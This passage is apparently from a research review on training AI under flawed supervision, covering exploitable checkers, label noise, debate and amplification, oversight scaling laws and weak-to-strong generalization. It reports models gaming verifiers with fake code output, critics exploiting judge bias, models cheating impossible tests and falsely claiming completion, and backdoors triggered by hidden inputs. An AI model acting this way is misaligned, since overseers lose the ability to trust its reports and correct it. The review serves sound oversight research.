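Accepting wrong answers did more lasting damage. One checker accepted any answer close enough to the true one. By about step 50, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer the models gave, so greater precision earned little extra reward and progress stalled. Another accepted any output that contained the word "python". The models began writing what looked like Python code followed by an invented result. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy collapsed to 0.6 percent by the end of training, compared with 85.6 percent with an accurate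 checker. When the accepted word was "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3 percent rather than collapsing, because a model can begin with that word and still do the sum correctly.

A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the true answer initially let through fewer wrong answers than one that accepted them on both sides, but the models trained with it ended up worse, especially OLMo. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the one-sided rule pushed the models toward consistently overestimating or underestimating.

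These errors were systematic, but they depended on features of the answer, not on how hard the question was. If the supervisor always rejected correct answers to a hard question, that question would give the learner no useful signal. If the supervisor accepts a particular wrong answer, the learner can be rewarded every time it gives that answer. When Egashira and colleagues substituted an accurate checker at every tenth step, they prevented most of the stalling, but they had to substitute it at every second step to prevent the collapse. Nobody would have an accurate checker for cases that the supervisor cannot judge or solve.

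### Mistakes by models and people

Some earlier research suggested that a model could learn almost as well from wrong answers as from correct ones. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) rechecked a dataset used to support this claim. It was supposed to contain only a model's wrong answers, but they found that at least 16 percent were correct.

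They removed these and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining 12,769 problems. It scored 8 to 10 points lower than a model trained on correct answers, and no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. As the share of wrong answers in the training data rose from 10 to 100 percent, the drop in score grew from 1.5 to 9.8 points.

The model earned 149 percent more reward on the wrong labels than on clean data. The wrong answers came from the same model, so it could easily produce them again. A developer who watched only the reward would have thought the wrong labels were working better.

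Zhu and Kang also tested the effect of real human errors, in a task that turns questions into database queries. They checked 600 examples from BIRD, a popular training set, and corrected 372. Five models were each 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones. Repairing invalid mathematics questions also helped R-Zero's base model.

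These two experiments resemble the problem of hard cases more than random flips do. The wrong mathematics answers came from problems on which the model had made a mistake, and the human errors partly came from ambiguous questions. But one mathematics set had only wrong answers, so its errors weren't concentrated on particular problems, and the researchers drew the 600 database examples at random. They did not test whether harder examples had more errors, or what happens when a search selects them.

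### Can a different loss ignore wrong labels?

The damage from random errors also depends on how strongly the loss responds to a surprising label. Lin and Ie (2026), in *How Fast Should a Model Commit to Supervision?*, studied a family of losses

$$\ell_q = \frac{1-P^{1-q}}{1-q}$$

where P is the probability that the model gives to the labeled answer. As q approaches 1, this becomes the usual cross-entropy loss, −ln P. At q = 0, it corresponds to ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward for an exact match. Compared with q = 0, each label's effect on the model's parameters is multiplied by P^−q. If the model gives a label a probability of one in a thousand, that factor is 1,000 at q = 1 but only 178 at q = 0.75.

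Lin and Ie trained the small model Qwen 3 0.6B on FinQA, a set of numerical questions about financial data. They replaced 20 percent of the training answers with answers to other questions. At q = 1, this lowered all three measures of accuracy by 6 to 7 points, and single-answer accuracy fell from 21.9 to 15.6 percent. At q = 0.75, single-answer accuracy fell only from 30.5 to 29.6 percent, and the other two measures fell by half a point or less. Most of these figures come from a single training run.

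The swapped answers were random, so the experiment doesn't test a supervisor that repeats the same mistake on hard cases. Training with a low q also can't distinguish wrong labels from correct labels that the model gives low probability, and adversarial training is meant to supply correct labels of that kind. At q = 0.5 or below, the same model learned nothing even from clean labels, because it gave the right answers too little probability at the start.

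### Errors that increase with difficulty

Uy (2026), in *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, concentrated errors on hard cases, but with simple classifiers and small datasets about tumors, banknotes and telescope signals. The classifier was given labels either for the examples it was least sure about or for random examples. In one condition, all labels were equally likely to be wrong. In another, the average error rate was the same, but harder examples were more likely to be mislabeled.

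On the tumor data, concentrating the errors reduced the advantage of requesting uncertain examples by about an extra percentage point at six of eight error rates. It had no clear effect on the other two datasets. Even with an average error rate of 30 percent, requesting uncertain examples did at least as well as random selection, averaged over the whole labeling process.

This is mildly reassuring, but Uy kept every example's chance of error below 45 percent, so correct labels still outnumbered wrong ones among the hardest examples and averaging could work. None of these experiments combines an adversarial search with a supervisor that is usually wrong on the cases the search finds.

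### Correcting for a known error rate

If a developer knows a checker's error rates, they can adjust the rewards to cancel the average effect of its errors. One method subtracts a, the fraction of wrong answers the checker accepts, from every reward and divides the result by J, which is 1 minus both error rates. If the checker accepts 10 percent of wrong answers and rejects 20 percent of correct ones, J is 0.7. An accepted answer then earns (1 − 0.1)/0.7, or about 1.29, and a rejected one earns (0 − 0.1)/0.7, or about −0.14. On average, correct answers earn exactly 1 and wrong answers earn 0, as with a perfect checker. The smaller J is, the more this division magnifies random variation in the rewards.

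According to Gupta and Joshi, a correction of this sort improved mathematics scores by up to 6.7 points when researchers estimated the error rates from a labeled sample. But the correction assumes that the error rates depend only on whether an answer is correct, not on the particular question. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) calls label errors that depend only on the true class "class-conditional noise" and those that vary with the individual case "instance-dependent noise".

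In practice, error rates can vary greatly with difficulty. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's review, a model that judged answers without a reference answer rejected 0.6 percent of correct answers to the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0 percent to the hardest quarter. An average of the two rates would be far from either, and an adversarial search moves the training set toward harder problems.

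The correction can even increase the advantage of wrong answers. Suppose the search finds a kind of question on which the checker from the example above accepts 80 percent of wrong answers but only 30 percent of correct ones. Before correction, wrong answers earn an average reward of 0.8 and correct ones 0.3. After a correction based on the checker's usual error rates, wrong answers earn 1.0 and correct ones about 0.29. The gap in favor of wrong answers grows from 0.5 to about 0.71.

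Zhu and Kang tested a related correction on their mathematics problems and gave it the true overall error rate. With half the labels wrong, it still did not consistently improve on ordinary training. On the database queries, models trained with it scored 5.1 to 16.3 points lower than models trained on corrected data.

A developer could measure the error rates again on the cases that the search finds, but this requires correct labels for at least a sample of them. Even knowing that the supervisor is always wrong on a certain kind of case helps only with some tasks, such as yes-or-no questions, where the developer can reverse the label. Knowing that the reference answer to a mathematics problem is wrong doesn't reveal the right one.

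## Can assistance make a supervisor competent on a case beyond it?

If a supervisor is usually wrong about some kind of case, averaging its labels won't produce the right one, and neither will correcting for its error rate on other kinds of cases. A developer can instead try to give the supervisor enough help to judge the case. Most proposals for scalable oversight do this with AI assistants, in the hope that the models available to check a learner's work will improve along with the learner.

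### Christiano's assisted overseer

In 2018 Paul Christiano, lead author of the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, discussed how to train a system that never fails catastrophically, even on rare or unfamiliar inputs. One method was adversarial training, in which an overseer recognizes the failures that an adversary finds. Christiano thought this was much more likely to work if the overseer was significantly smarter than the system being trained. He hoped to build such an overseer by letting a person work with many copies of an AI model, which he called amplification.

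This overseer has an easier job than someone who grades answers, because it only has to decide whether the learner behaved acceptably. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, a post that develops Christiano's proposal, defines acceptable behavior to include honest mistakes and doing nothing useful. This lower standard helps less when the harm is hidden, because a program with a deliberate backdoor can look just like a safe one.

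Sometimes the adversary can't construct the input that would cause a failure. The post's example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number known to be the product of two primes, which nobody had factored at the time. A deceptive model could behave well until the factors appeared in its input, perhaps years after training. The adversary would have to factor the number to test this directly.

Christiano's solution was to relax the adversary's task so that it only has to describe a class of inputs, such as "any text that contains the factors of RSA-2048", rather than produce one. He called this description a pseudo-input. The rules have to limit what a pseudo-input can describe. If the adversary could submit "any input that makes the learner behave catastrophically", every learner would fail by definition, and the case would be invalid in the same way as a maze whose goal is walled in.

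With a pseudo-input, the overseer has no response from the learner to look at. It must estimate how likely such an input is to come up in use, and how likely the learner is to behave unacceptably if it does. If one conversation in a million will contain the factors and the learner would misbehave in 90 percent of those, the risk is 0.9 in a million per conversation.

To make the second estimate, the overseer has to infer the learner's behavior from its internal workings, using tools that a deceptive model can't fool. Relaxed adversarial training therefore makes the adversary's job easier but the overseer's harder. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* explores related ways to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure without finding an input that causes it.

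An amplified overseer also consists partly of copies of the learner, and those copies may share the fault the overseer is supposed to detect. The post suggests using copies of an older version of the learner that the developers already trust. That version would have to be good enough to oversee its successor.

### Four ways to find a bug

Suppose a learner has written a billing program of 20,000 lines, and the supervisor has to label it correct or incorrect. The program should charge a late fee when a customer pays more than 30 days after the date of the bill. To count the days, it divides the hours between the two dates by 24 and rounds down. But where the clocks go forward in March, one day has only 23 hours. If a customer is billed at noon on March 1 and pays at noon on April 1, 31 days have passed but only 743 hours. The program counts 30 days and doesn't charge the fee. A supervisor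 with one afternoon can't read the whole program, and any tests with dates in July will pass.

The simplest form of help is a written critique. Suppose a second model reads the program and reports that its day-counting function gives the wrong number of days between March 1 and April 1. The supervisor runs the function on those dates, gets 30, and sees on a calendar that the answer should be 31. Finding the bug may have required reading thousands of lines of code, but checking the critique takes a couple of minutes. But if the critic finds nothing, the supervisor learns little unless they know how often it misses such bugs.

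In amplification, the supervisor divides the work among copies of a model, asking one whether the program reads bills correctly, another whether it counts days correctly, and a third whether it applies the fee correctly. Each copy can divide its question further, and the supervisor combines the answers. Developers then train a new model to give the combined answer, and the supervisor uses copies of that model in the next round. If each round preserves accuracy, the supervisor and the copies can eventually judge programs together that none of them could judge alone.

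Recursive reward modeling, which Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, trains assistants to help with evaluation. The supervisor might first train one model to write tests and another to explain what a function does, each with a reward model based on the supervisor's own verdicts. Tests and explanations should be easier to judge than the billing program. The supervisor then judges the program with help from both assistants, and these verdicts train another reward model, which is used to train the model that writes the program. That model can later help evaluate something larger, such as a company's entire accounting system.

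Amplification and recursive reward modeling depend heavily on how the supervisor divides the work. In the billing program, one function correctly counts hours and another correctly divides by 24. Someone who reviews either function alone will find nothing wrong, because the mistake is in the assumption that connects them, that every day has 24 hours. To catch it, someone has to think to ask whether that assumption is true.

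In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, one model defends the program and another attacks it. The supervisor's verdict determines which one earns the reward, so the attacker has an incentive to question the defender's claims. For example, the attacker claims that the program wrongly omits the fee for a bill dated March 1 and paid on April 1. The defender answers that the interval is 744 hours, or 31 days. The attacker replies that it is 743 hours because the clocks changed. The supervisor then only has to decide how many hours passed between two moments. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, in which an argument about a large software change depends on which version of a library is installed.

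### What debate theory guarantees

Debate can be efficient because each round halves the part of the problem in dispute. Suppose the debaters disagree about the result of a computation with a million steps. The defender states what the result should be at the halfway point, and the attacker chooses which half to dispute. They repeat this with the chosen half. After about 20 rounds, a single step remains for the supervisor to check.

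Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that a judge with limited computing power, watching a debate in which both sides play perfectly, can correctly settle problems far harder than it could solve alone. The proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so the one attacking a claim can always find an error if one exists. It also assumes that the judge answers the last, smallest question in the debate correctly.

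Real debaters can't always find the error. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe work at OpenAI in 2019 on how non-expert evaluators could get correct answers from experts. Barnes later described a problem that had come up in practice, called obfuscated arguments, in which a debater breaks a false claim into so many difficult parts that nobody can tell which part is false.

Suppose the billing program's yearly total doesn't match the bank's records, so both debaters know the program has a bug. The defender separately claims that each of the program's 1,000 functions is correct. If neither debater can find the bug, the attacker can only guess, and will pick a correct function 999 times out of 1,000. The supervisor checks that function, finds nothing wrong and rewards the defender.

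Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a large number that is the product of two primes. A fast test shows that the number isn't prime, but doesn't reveal its factors. A dishonest debater can claim that it is prime, divide the possible factors into ranges and assert that no range contains a factor. The opponent knows that at least one of these assertions is false, but would have to factor the number to say which.

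An earlier solution, doubly-efficient debate, requires the debater to write out a complete argument that people can check. For the billing program, the debater would have to write documentation explaining why every part works, detailed enough to answer any plausible objection in advance. The debaters could no longer settle the matter by examining a small part of the argument.

### Prover-estimator debate

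Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a debate in which the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. The prover, Alice, breaks her claim into a few subclaims. The estimator, Bob, gives a probability for each combination of true and false subclaims. Alice then picks a subclaim to break down further and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. This continues until the subclaim is small enough for a person to check.

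Alice gains points if she is right about the direction of Bob's error and loses points if she is wrong. In the earlier rounds, her score depends on whether Bob's probability for a claim is consistent with his probabilities for its parts. In the last round, it depends on the person's verdict. Bob's score is the negative of hers.

Suppose the billing program has four parts. Exactly one is wrong, but neither Alice nor Bob can tell which. Bob says that each part has a 75 percent chance of being correct and that exactly one is wrong, so the program as a whole is certainly incorrect. Alice picks a part at random, says that 75 percent is too low, and a person checks the part. Three times out of four it is correct, and she gains 0.25. One time in four it is wrong, and she loses 0.75. Her average gain is

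$$\tfrac{3}{4}(0.25) - \tfrac{1}{4}(0.75) = 0$$

Alice therefore gains nothing by hiding a bug that she can't find herself. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove more generally that, for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy that needs computing power comparable to hers and leaves her almost nothing to gain from his errors on average. An honest Alice can still win against any Bob if she can answer all the subclaims in her argument and the argument is stable.

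An argument is stable if small doubts about its subclaims cause only a small doubt about its conclusion. If each subclaim has at most an ε probability of turning out differently, the conclusion has at most a ρε probability of changing, where ρ measures the argument's sensitivity. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, two-thirds of studies found a drug effective, and ρ is 4 for the claim that a majority of studies support the drug. ρ is also 4 for a program that needs all four of its parts to work, because a 1 percent chance of a fault in each part can give the program up to a 4 percent chance of failing.

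The requirement is strict, because if Alice breaks down her claim d times in succession, the theorem guarantees her an average reward of only 1/ρ^(d+1) for honesty. Splitting a program into four parts, and each part into four again, for five rounds in total, would cover 1,024 functions. With ρ equal to 4, Alice's guaranteed average reward would then be 1/4,096 of a point, although up to a full point is at stake in the last round. Distinguishing such a small reward from noise would take a lot of computation.

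The protocol takes less work than checking the whole argument only if ρ is much smaller than the number of subclaims at each step. Alice would therefore need overlapping evidence, such as several tests that could each expose the same bug, so that the conclusion doesn't depend on any one of them. She also can't offer many subclaims at once, because the bound on Bob's computation grows at least eightfold with each one she adds.

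Some correct claims have no stable argument, and the protocol rejects them because it can't distinguish them from false claims with equally unstable arguments. So even if all the theory's assumptions hold, a supervisor may reject a correct program, though it is unlikely to approve a faulty one. The original proof contained an error in the definition of stability, which a July 2026 version corrects. Like earlier debate theory, the proof assumes that the final human verdict is correct.

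### Are judges more accurate with help?

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites work by William Saunders and others (2022) and Nat McAleese and others (2024), which found that critiques written by models helped people notice flaws in summaries and code. The models also reported problems that didn't exist. Saunders's team found that larger models were better critics, but that their own work was harder to critique.

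*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate by having two models argue for different answers to a question about a science-fiction story that they could read but the judge could not. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer and the judge can ask it questions. Human judges were more accurate than AI judges.

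Part of this benefit probably came from evidence in the story that the judge couldn't otherwise see. In a study led by Zachary Kenton later in 2024, debate's advantage was smaller and less consistent on some mathematics, coding and logic problems where judges had all the relevant information. Those problems are closer to the billing program, where the supervisor has all 20,000 lines and still can't find the bug.

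Elasky and colleagues also let the judge see everything. They used 976 programming contest problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed an answer and argued for it, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model then judged whether the answer was right. The researchers compared this with consultancy, where the judge heard only from the proposer. Their measure, macro-F1, gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

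The critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairs of strong and weak models and made no difference in the other two. Where it helped, judges approved wrong answers 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often but rejected about as many correct answers as before. Almost all of the gain came from the critic's first message, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. This suggests that a single critique may be as useful as a full debate for labeling finished answers.

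In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic was no better than the unaided judge at recognizing wrong answers. These judges also checked less for themselves. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B did some checking of its own in 67 to 82 percent of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 percent with one. This is like a supervisor repeating the critique of the billing program without running the function. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but it makes sense that a critic can't help if it makes the same mistake as the judge, such as assuming that every day has 24 hours.

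Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, deliberately included judges with mistaken beliefs. Human participants chose between a true and a false statement about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, which is hypothetical life built from mirror images of natural molecules. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. In each condition, about half of the participants began with a false general belief about the topic. The researchers also tested AI judges and instructed some of them to hold a true or false belief about the topic.

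| Judge and type of help | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, one model arguing for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with a true belief, debate | 91.4% | 93.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with a false belief, debate | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with a false belief, debate | 3.5% | 20.2% |

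Individual people gave 38 correct answers out of 92 before the debate and 53 after it. Despite this improvement, 42 percent of them still chose the false statement after the debate, so one person's verdict would be a poor training label. People who were more confident afterward were more often right, and 75 percent of judgments with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were correct.

The results for AI judges are harder to interpret. Carro and colleagues told them to answer from the assigned point of view but to change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A judge that kept its false belief may have been following the first instruction. When the judges had no assigned belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, but that drop could be due to chance. The researchers wrote the true and false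 statements themselves, and no subject experts checked them.

### Training against an assisted judge

During training, the learner can adapt to exploit the judge's weaknesses, so assistance has to keep working as the learner changes. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested this on competition-style mathematics problems. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model supplies the verdicts. The learner was comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 66 percent of the problems itself. The judge didn't change during training. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

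When the judge worked alone, the learner's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The judge also got worse at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, because the learner had found errors that the judge would accept. In the other version, the same model also learned to act as a critic, which received more reward when the judge rejected the solution. The judge stayed reliable for much longer in this version.

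The learner's accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent without the critic and 74.7 percent with it, compared with 77.3 percent when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. Debate therefore recovered about 45 percent of the gap. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak. A developer without the right answers can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so they wouldn't know when to stop training.

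The critic can exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, critiques became much longer, and the critic won on almost all problems because the judge favored long arguments. Limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this, but a critic may need more space to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach models to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the players. They describe a similar experiment by Wells and others in which solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

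*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an article by the research group FAR.AI, describes the general problem that an alignment method relying on a helper model can fail if the system it trains learns to exploit the helper. It argues that this is more likely when the helper directly supplies the training signal, and less likely when, for example, the helper is used to inspect the system and its results don't affect the system's reward.

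### Larger gaps in capability

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied what happens as the overseen system pulls further ahead. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, which oversees, and a usually more capable Houdini, which tries to defeat the oversight. From games between many pairs of models, they gave each model one rating as a Guard (G) and another as a Houdini (H). Using the formula for chess ratings, the Guard's chance of winning is

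$$P = \frac{1}{1+10^{(H-G)/400}}$$

The researchers then fitted lines showing how these ratings rise with a model's general ability, measured by its Chatbot Arena rating. If a Guard is far weaker than the Houdini, oversight can proceed in steps. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every step has to succeed, so if each of three steps has an 80 percent chance of success, the whole process has only a 51 percent chance.

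Engels and colleagues calculated the best number of steps for a gap of 400 points in general ability. With that number, the chance of successful oversight was 51.7 percent for debate, 13.5 percent for the party game Mafia, 10.0 percent for finding a hidden backdoor in code, and 9.4 percent for stopping an AI from escaping in a simulated war game. The chances were generally lower for larger gaps. Debate's figure is higher partly because a judge who guesses is right half the time, so 51.7 percent is hardly better than no oversight.

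The backdoor game resembles the billing program, except that the fault is deliberate. The Houdini inserted a fault that the program's normal tests didn't reveal, and the Guard inspected the code. Stronger Houdinis won more often, mainly because more of their backdoors worked. Their working backdoors were no more likely to deceive the Guard than those of weaker Houdinis.

These percentages are extrapolated from fitted lines, not observed, and they come from simple games with models that are now well out of date. The debate game also relies on the two debaters competing, and Engels and colleagues warn that advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge.

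### Did anyone test the cases that judges get wrong?

None of these experiments specifically selected cases that the unaided judge had got wrong. Carro and colleagues came closest by including many judges with false beliefs, but they describe their results as average-case. Their debaters defended assigned statements and did not search for especially convincing false claims.

For Claude Sonnet 4, debate hardly changed overall accuracy because it improved the judges who started with true beliefs and made those who started with false beliefs worse. If an adversarial search had selected the cases on which the judge started with a false belief, debate would have made the labels less accurate.

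Even assistance that works equally well on every kind of case may not be enough. Suppose the learner is wrong on 1 percent of yes-or-no cases and the unaided supervisor on 10 percent, with independent errors. The supervisor will be wrong in about 92 percent of their disagreements. If assistance halves the supervisor's error rate to 5 percent, the search will collect half as many wrong labels, but the supervisor will still be wrong in 84 percent of the disagreements.

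A direct test would use difficult cases with known answers and keep those that the unaided judge gets wrong. Some judges would try these cases with assistance, and others would try them again without it. The second group is necessary because a judge who guessed wrong the first time may guess right the next, which would otherwise look like a benefit of the assistance. The researchers could then search for new cases on which the assisted judge fails, since an adversarial trainer would find those too.

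### When the parts are as hard to judge as the whole

The billing dispute ends with a question about the calendar that anyone can settle. Bowkis and colleagues argue that many important tasks don't break down so neatly. Their main concern is using AI for AI safety research, where a convincing but wrong conclusion could lead a company to release a dangerous system. Irving, who helped invent both debate and prover-estimator debate, is a co-author.

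One objection to dividing a question into smaller ones is that some of the smaller ones will still require difficult judgments. Suppose researchers run an experiment on a model that they deliberately trained to misbehave. Somebody has to decide how far the result applies to a model that nobody trained that way. Experts may disagree, and dividing the question further may not help. Amplification, recursive reward modeling and debate all assume that a person can give a clear and correct answer to each small question.

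Bowkis and colleagues accept that dividing a task is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question how often this is true in safety research. The parts may have to be much easier. If a conclusion depends on ten judgments and a supervisor has an independent 95 percent chance of getting each one right, all ten will be right only about 60 percent of the time. A single mistake would do less damage to an argument with overlapping evidence, which is one reason for prover-estimator debate's stability requirement.

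They also object that existing methods have no good way to combine pieces of evidence that could all be wrong for the same reason. Ten tests that each have a 50 percent chance of exposing the billing bug would all miss it only about one time in a thousand if they were independent. If all ten use dates in July, they will all miss it. Similarly, ten studies may all suggest that a model is safe because they rely on the same mistaken theory of how models behave.

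Prover-estimator debate offers a partial answer, because Bob gives probabilities for combinations of subclaims and can say that all ten tests are likely to fail together. But he can do this for only a few subclaims at a time, and the theory requires an agreed rule for deriving the conclusion from the subclaims. Safety research often has no such rule. Larger juries don't solve the problem either if the jurors share a mistake. When Carro and colleagues used panels of copies of one AI model, going from three judges to seven did not significantly improve accuracy.

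Some errors may be hard to catch because people wouldn't make them. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a research agent that builds a test for deceptive behavior and names the file `scheming_test.py`, which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. They also report that current models behave worse on very hard tasks. When a coding task was impossible, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and in 29 percent of samples GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished. Carefully selecting and training judges would help, but Bowkis and colleagues doubt it would be enough. They also expect some future safety arguments to use concepts that people can't follow at all.

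A supervisor may not need to label every case correctly. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) argue that debate training might be sufficient when stakes are low, because developers can tolerate a few mistakes and keep training the system while people use it. That argument doesn't cover the rare but disastrous failures for which developers most need adversarial training. For a stronger guarantee, they suggest methods that elicit the situations in which a system behaves badly. This would itself be an adversarial search, and somebody would still have to recognize the failures it found.

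## Can training do without a label on the cases the supervisor cannot judge?

Even with an assistant, the supervisor will be unable to judge some cases. A developer can drop these cases, hope that the learner works them out from labels on other cases, have the learner look for answers that are consistent with each other, or replace the supervisor's judgment with an automatic check of the result.

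### Letting the supervisor abstain

The simplest change is to add an "I cannot tell" button to the labeling form. Developers can then remove the case from the training set, or set it aside until the supervisor or the learner has improved. This keeps a likely wrong label out of the data, but the learner gets no correction on a case it may have failed.

Suppose a reviewer is asked to label 1,000 scripts as safe or malicious to train a monitor, and 20 of them are malicious. The reviewer abstains on 50 long, confusing scripts. Attackers try to be confusing, so 15 of those 50 are malicious. Dropping this 5 percent of the scripts removes 75 percent of the malicious ones, and the monitor trains on 945 safe scripts and 5 malicious ones. Its accuracy will probably look excellent, because the developer can measure it only on scripts the reviewer could judge.

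*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested how well several label-free methods work on such lopsided data. When 99 or 100 percent of the training sequences were safe, methods trained on them ranked a safe sequence of commands above a malicious one at most 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. These methods used no labels at all, so the result is only indirect evidence about abstention. A developer can keep the doubtful cases by giving them a cautious default label, as the injury project did with "unsure" passages, but some of those labels will be wrong.

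Abstention also requires the supervisor to notice when it cannot judge a case. Physicists in 1880 would not have abstained when asked about the aether. In the debate experiment by Carro and colleagues, people were wrong in a quarter of the judgments they were most confident about.

*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) automates the decision to abstain. A small model labels the training questions, and a separate network uses that model's internal activations to estimate how likely each label is to be correct. The learner then trains only on the labels with the highest estimates. The network needs questions with known answers, but these can come from a different benchmark.

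In one experiment, a supervisor with 0.6 billion parameters scored 52.6 percent on a group of general knowledge tests, but 98 percent of its labels that passed the filter were correct. A learner with 14 billion parameters scored 79.4 percent before training and 86.0 percent after training on randomly chosen labels from this supervisor. It scored 87.1 percent with filtered labels, about the same as the 87.0 percent with an equal number of correct labels. On competition mathematics, only 69 percent of the labels that passed the filter were correct.

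Uzunoğlu and colleagues note that filtering by simpler signals, such as the supervisor's stated confidence, often keeps confident errors and discards correct answers that the supervisor was unsure about. Their network avoids many of these mistakes, but it became less reliable when they moved it to a different kind of task, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. It also tends to keep easy questions, which they count as a benefit because learners do well when they start with easy material. But someone training adversarially wants the hard cases that such a filter discards.

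Even a filter that works equally well on every case will let through more errors after an adversarial search. Suppose it passes 90 percent of correct labels and 10 percent of wrong ones. If the supervisor is right on 95 percent of ordinary cases, more than 99 percent of the labels that pass will be correct. If the search finds cases on which the supervisor is right only 10 percent of the time, half of the labels that pass will be wrong, and the filter will discard 82 percent of the cases.

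Uzunoğlu and colleagues used ordinary benchmark questions and did not search for wrong labels that their network would treat as reliable. The injury project offered an "unsure" option on adversarial passages, but its classifier learned so little from them that we can't tell how much the option helped.

### Learning more than the supervisor knows

A model may not need correct labels on the hardest cases if it has already learned what the task requires. A language model that can write complicated code probably has some internal representation of whether code does what the user asked. Flawed labels might be enough to indicate which of its representations the developer wants it to use.

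Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this idea at OpenAI by using small models in place of human supervisors. They trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then trained a much larger model on those imperfect labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct labels, which gave the highest score they could reasonably hope for. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

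$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{learner's score} - \text{supervisor's score}}{\text{score with correct labels} - \text{supervisor's score}}$$

If the supervisor scores 60 percent, the learner scores 75 and a learner trained on correct labels scores 90, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A learner that does no better than its supervisor has a PGR of 0.

The learners almost always outperformed their supervisors. On 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when it learned from a GPT-2-level model. Results on chess puzzles were mixed, and learners with the smallest supervisors recovered almost none of the gap. On the data that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, learners usually recovered only about 10 percent of the gap, and rarely more than 20 percent. This is discouraging for RLHF, because developers rely on human labels most often for predicting which answer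 people prefer.

Burns and colleagues improved results on the language questions by adding a loss term that rewards the learner for confidence in its own answer, even when the label contradicts it. With the largest learner and the smallest supervisor, this raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. But when an adversarial search finds a case where the learner and supervisor disagree, the term favors the learner's answer whether that answer is correct or is the failure the search was meant to fix.

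### Does the learner copy the supervisor's errors?

The main doubt about weak-to-strong generalization is that the training objective rewards imitation. A learner that fits its supervisor's labels perfectly will repeat all the supervisor's mistakes and recover none of the performance gap. Burns and colleagues expect this to happen with unlimited data, so the benefit depends on the learner imitating its supervisor imperfectly.

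The learners showed signs of copying their supervisors' mistakes. When the supervisor was much weaker than the learner, the learner's true accuracy often rose at first and then fell, well before it had seen all the data once. On the language questions, stopping training at the best moment would have raised the PGR by 15 percentage points, but finding that moment requires correct labels. The learners also agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. If a supervisor is right on 70 percent of cases and the learner agrees with it on 80 percent, they must share a wrong answer on at least 10 percent.

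More encouragingly, larger learners copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones. A small model's mistakes may look arbitrary to a large one, which makes them hard to imitate. Human mistakes could be easier to imitate, because language models learn from so much human writing. A future model may be very good at predicting what a person would say, including when that person is wrong. Burns and colleagues list this as one of the main differences between their experiment and the real problem. Another is that their learners had already been trained on human-level answers to similar tasks, whereas no one has written down the answers to tasks that people can't do.

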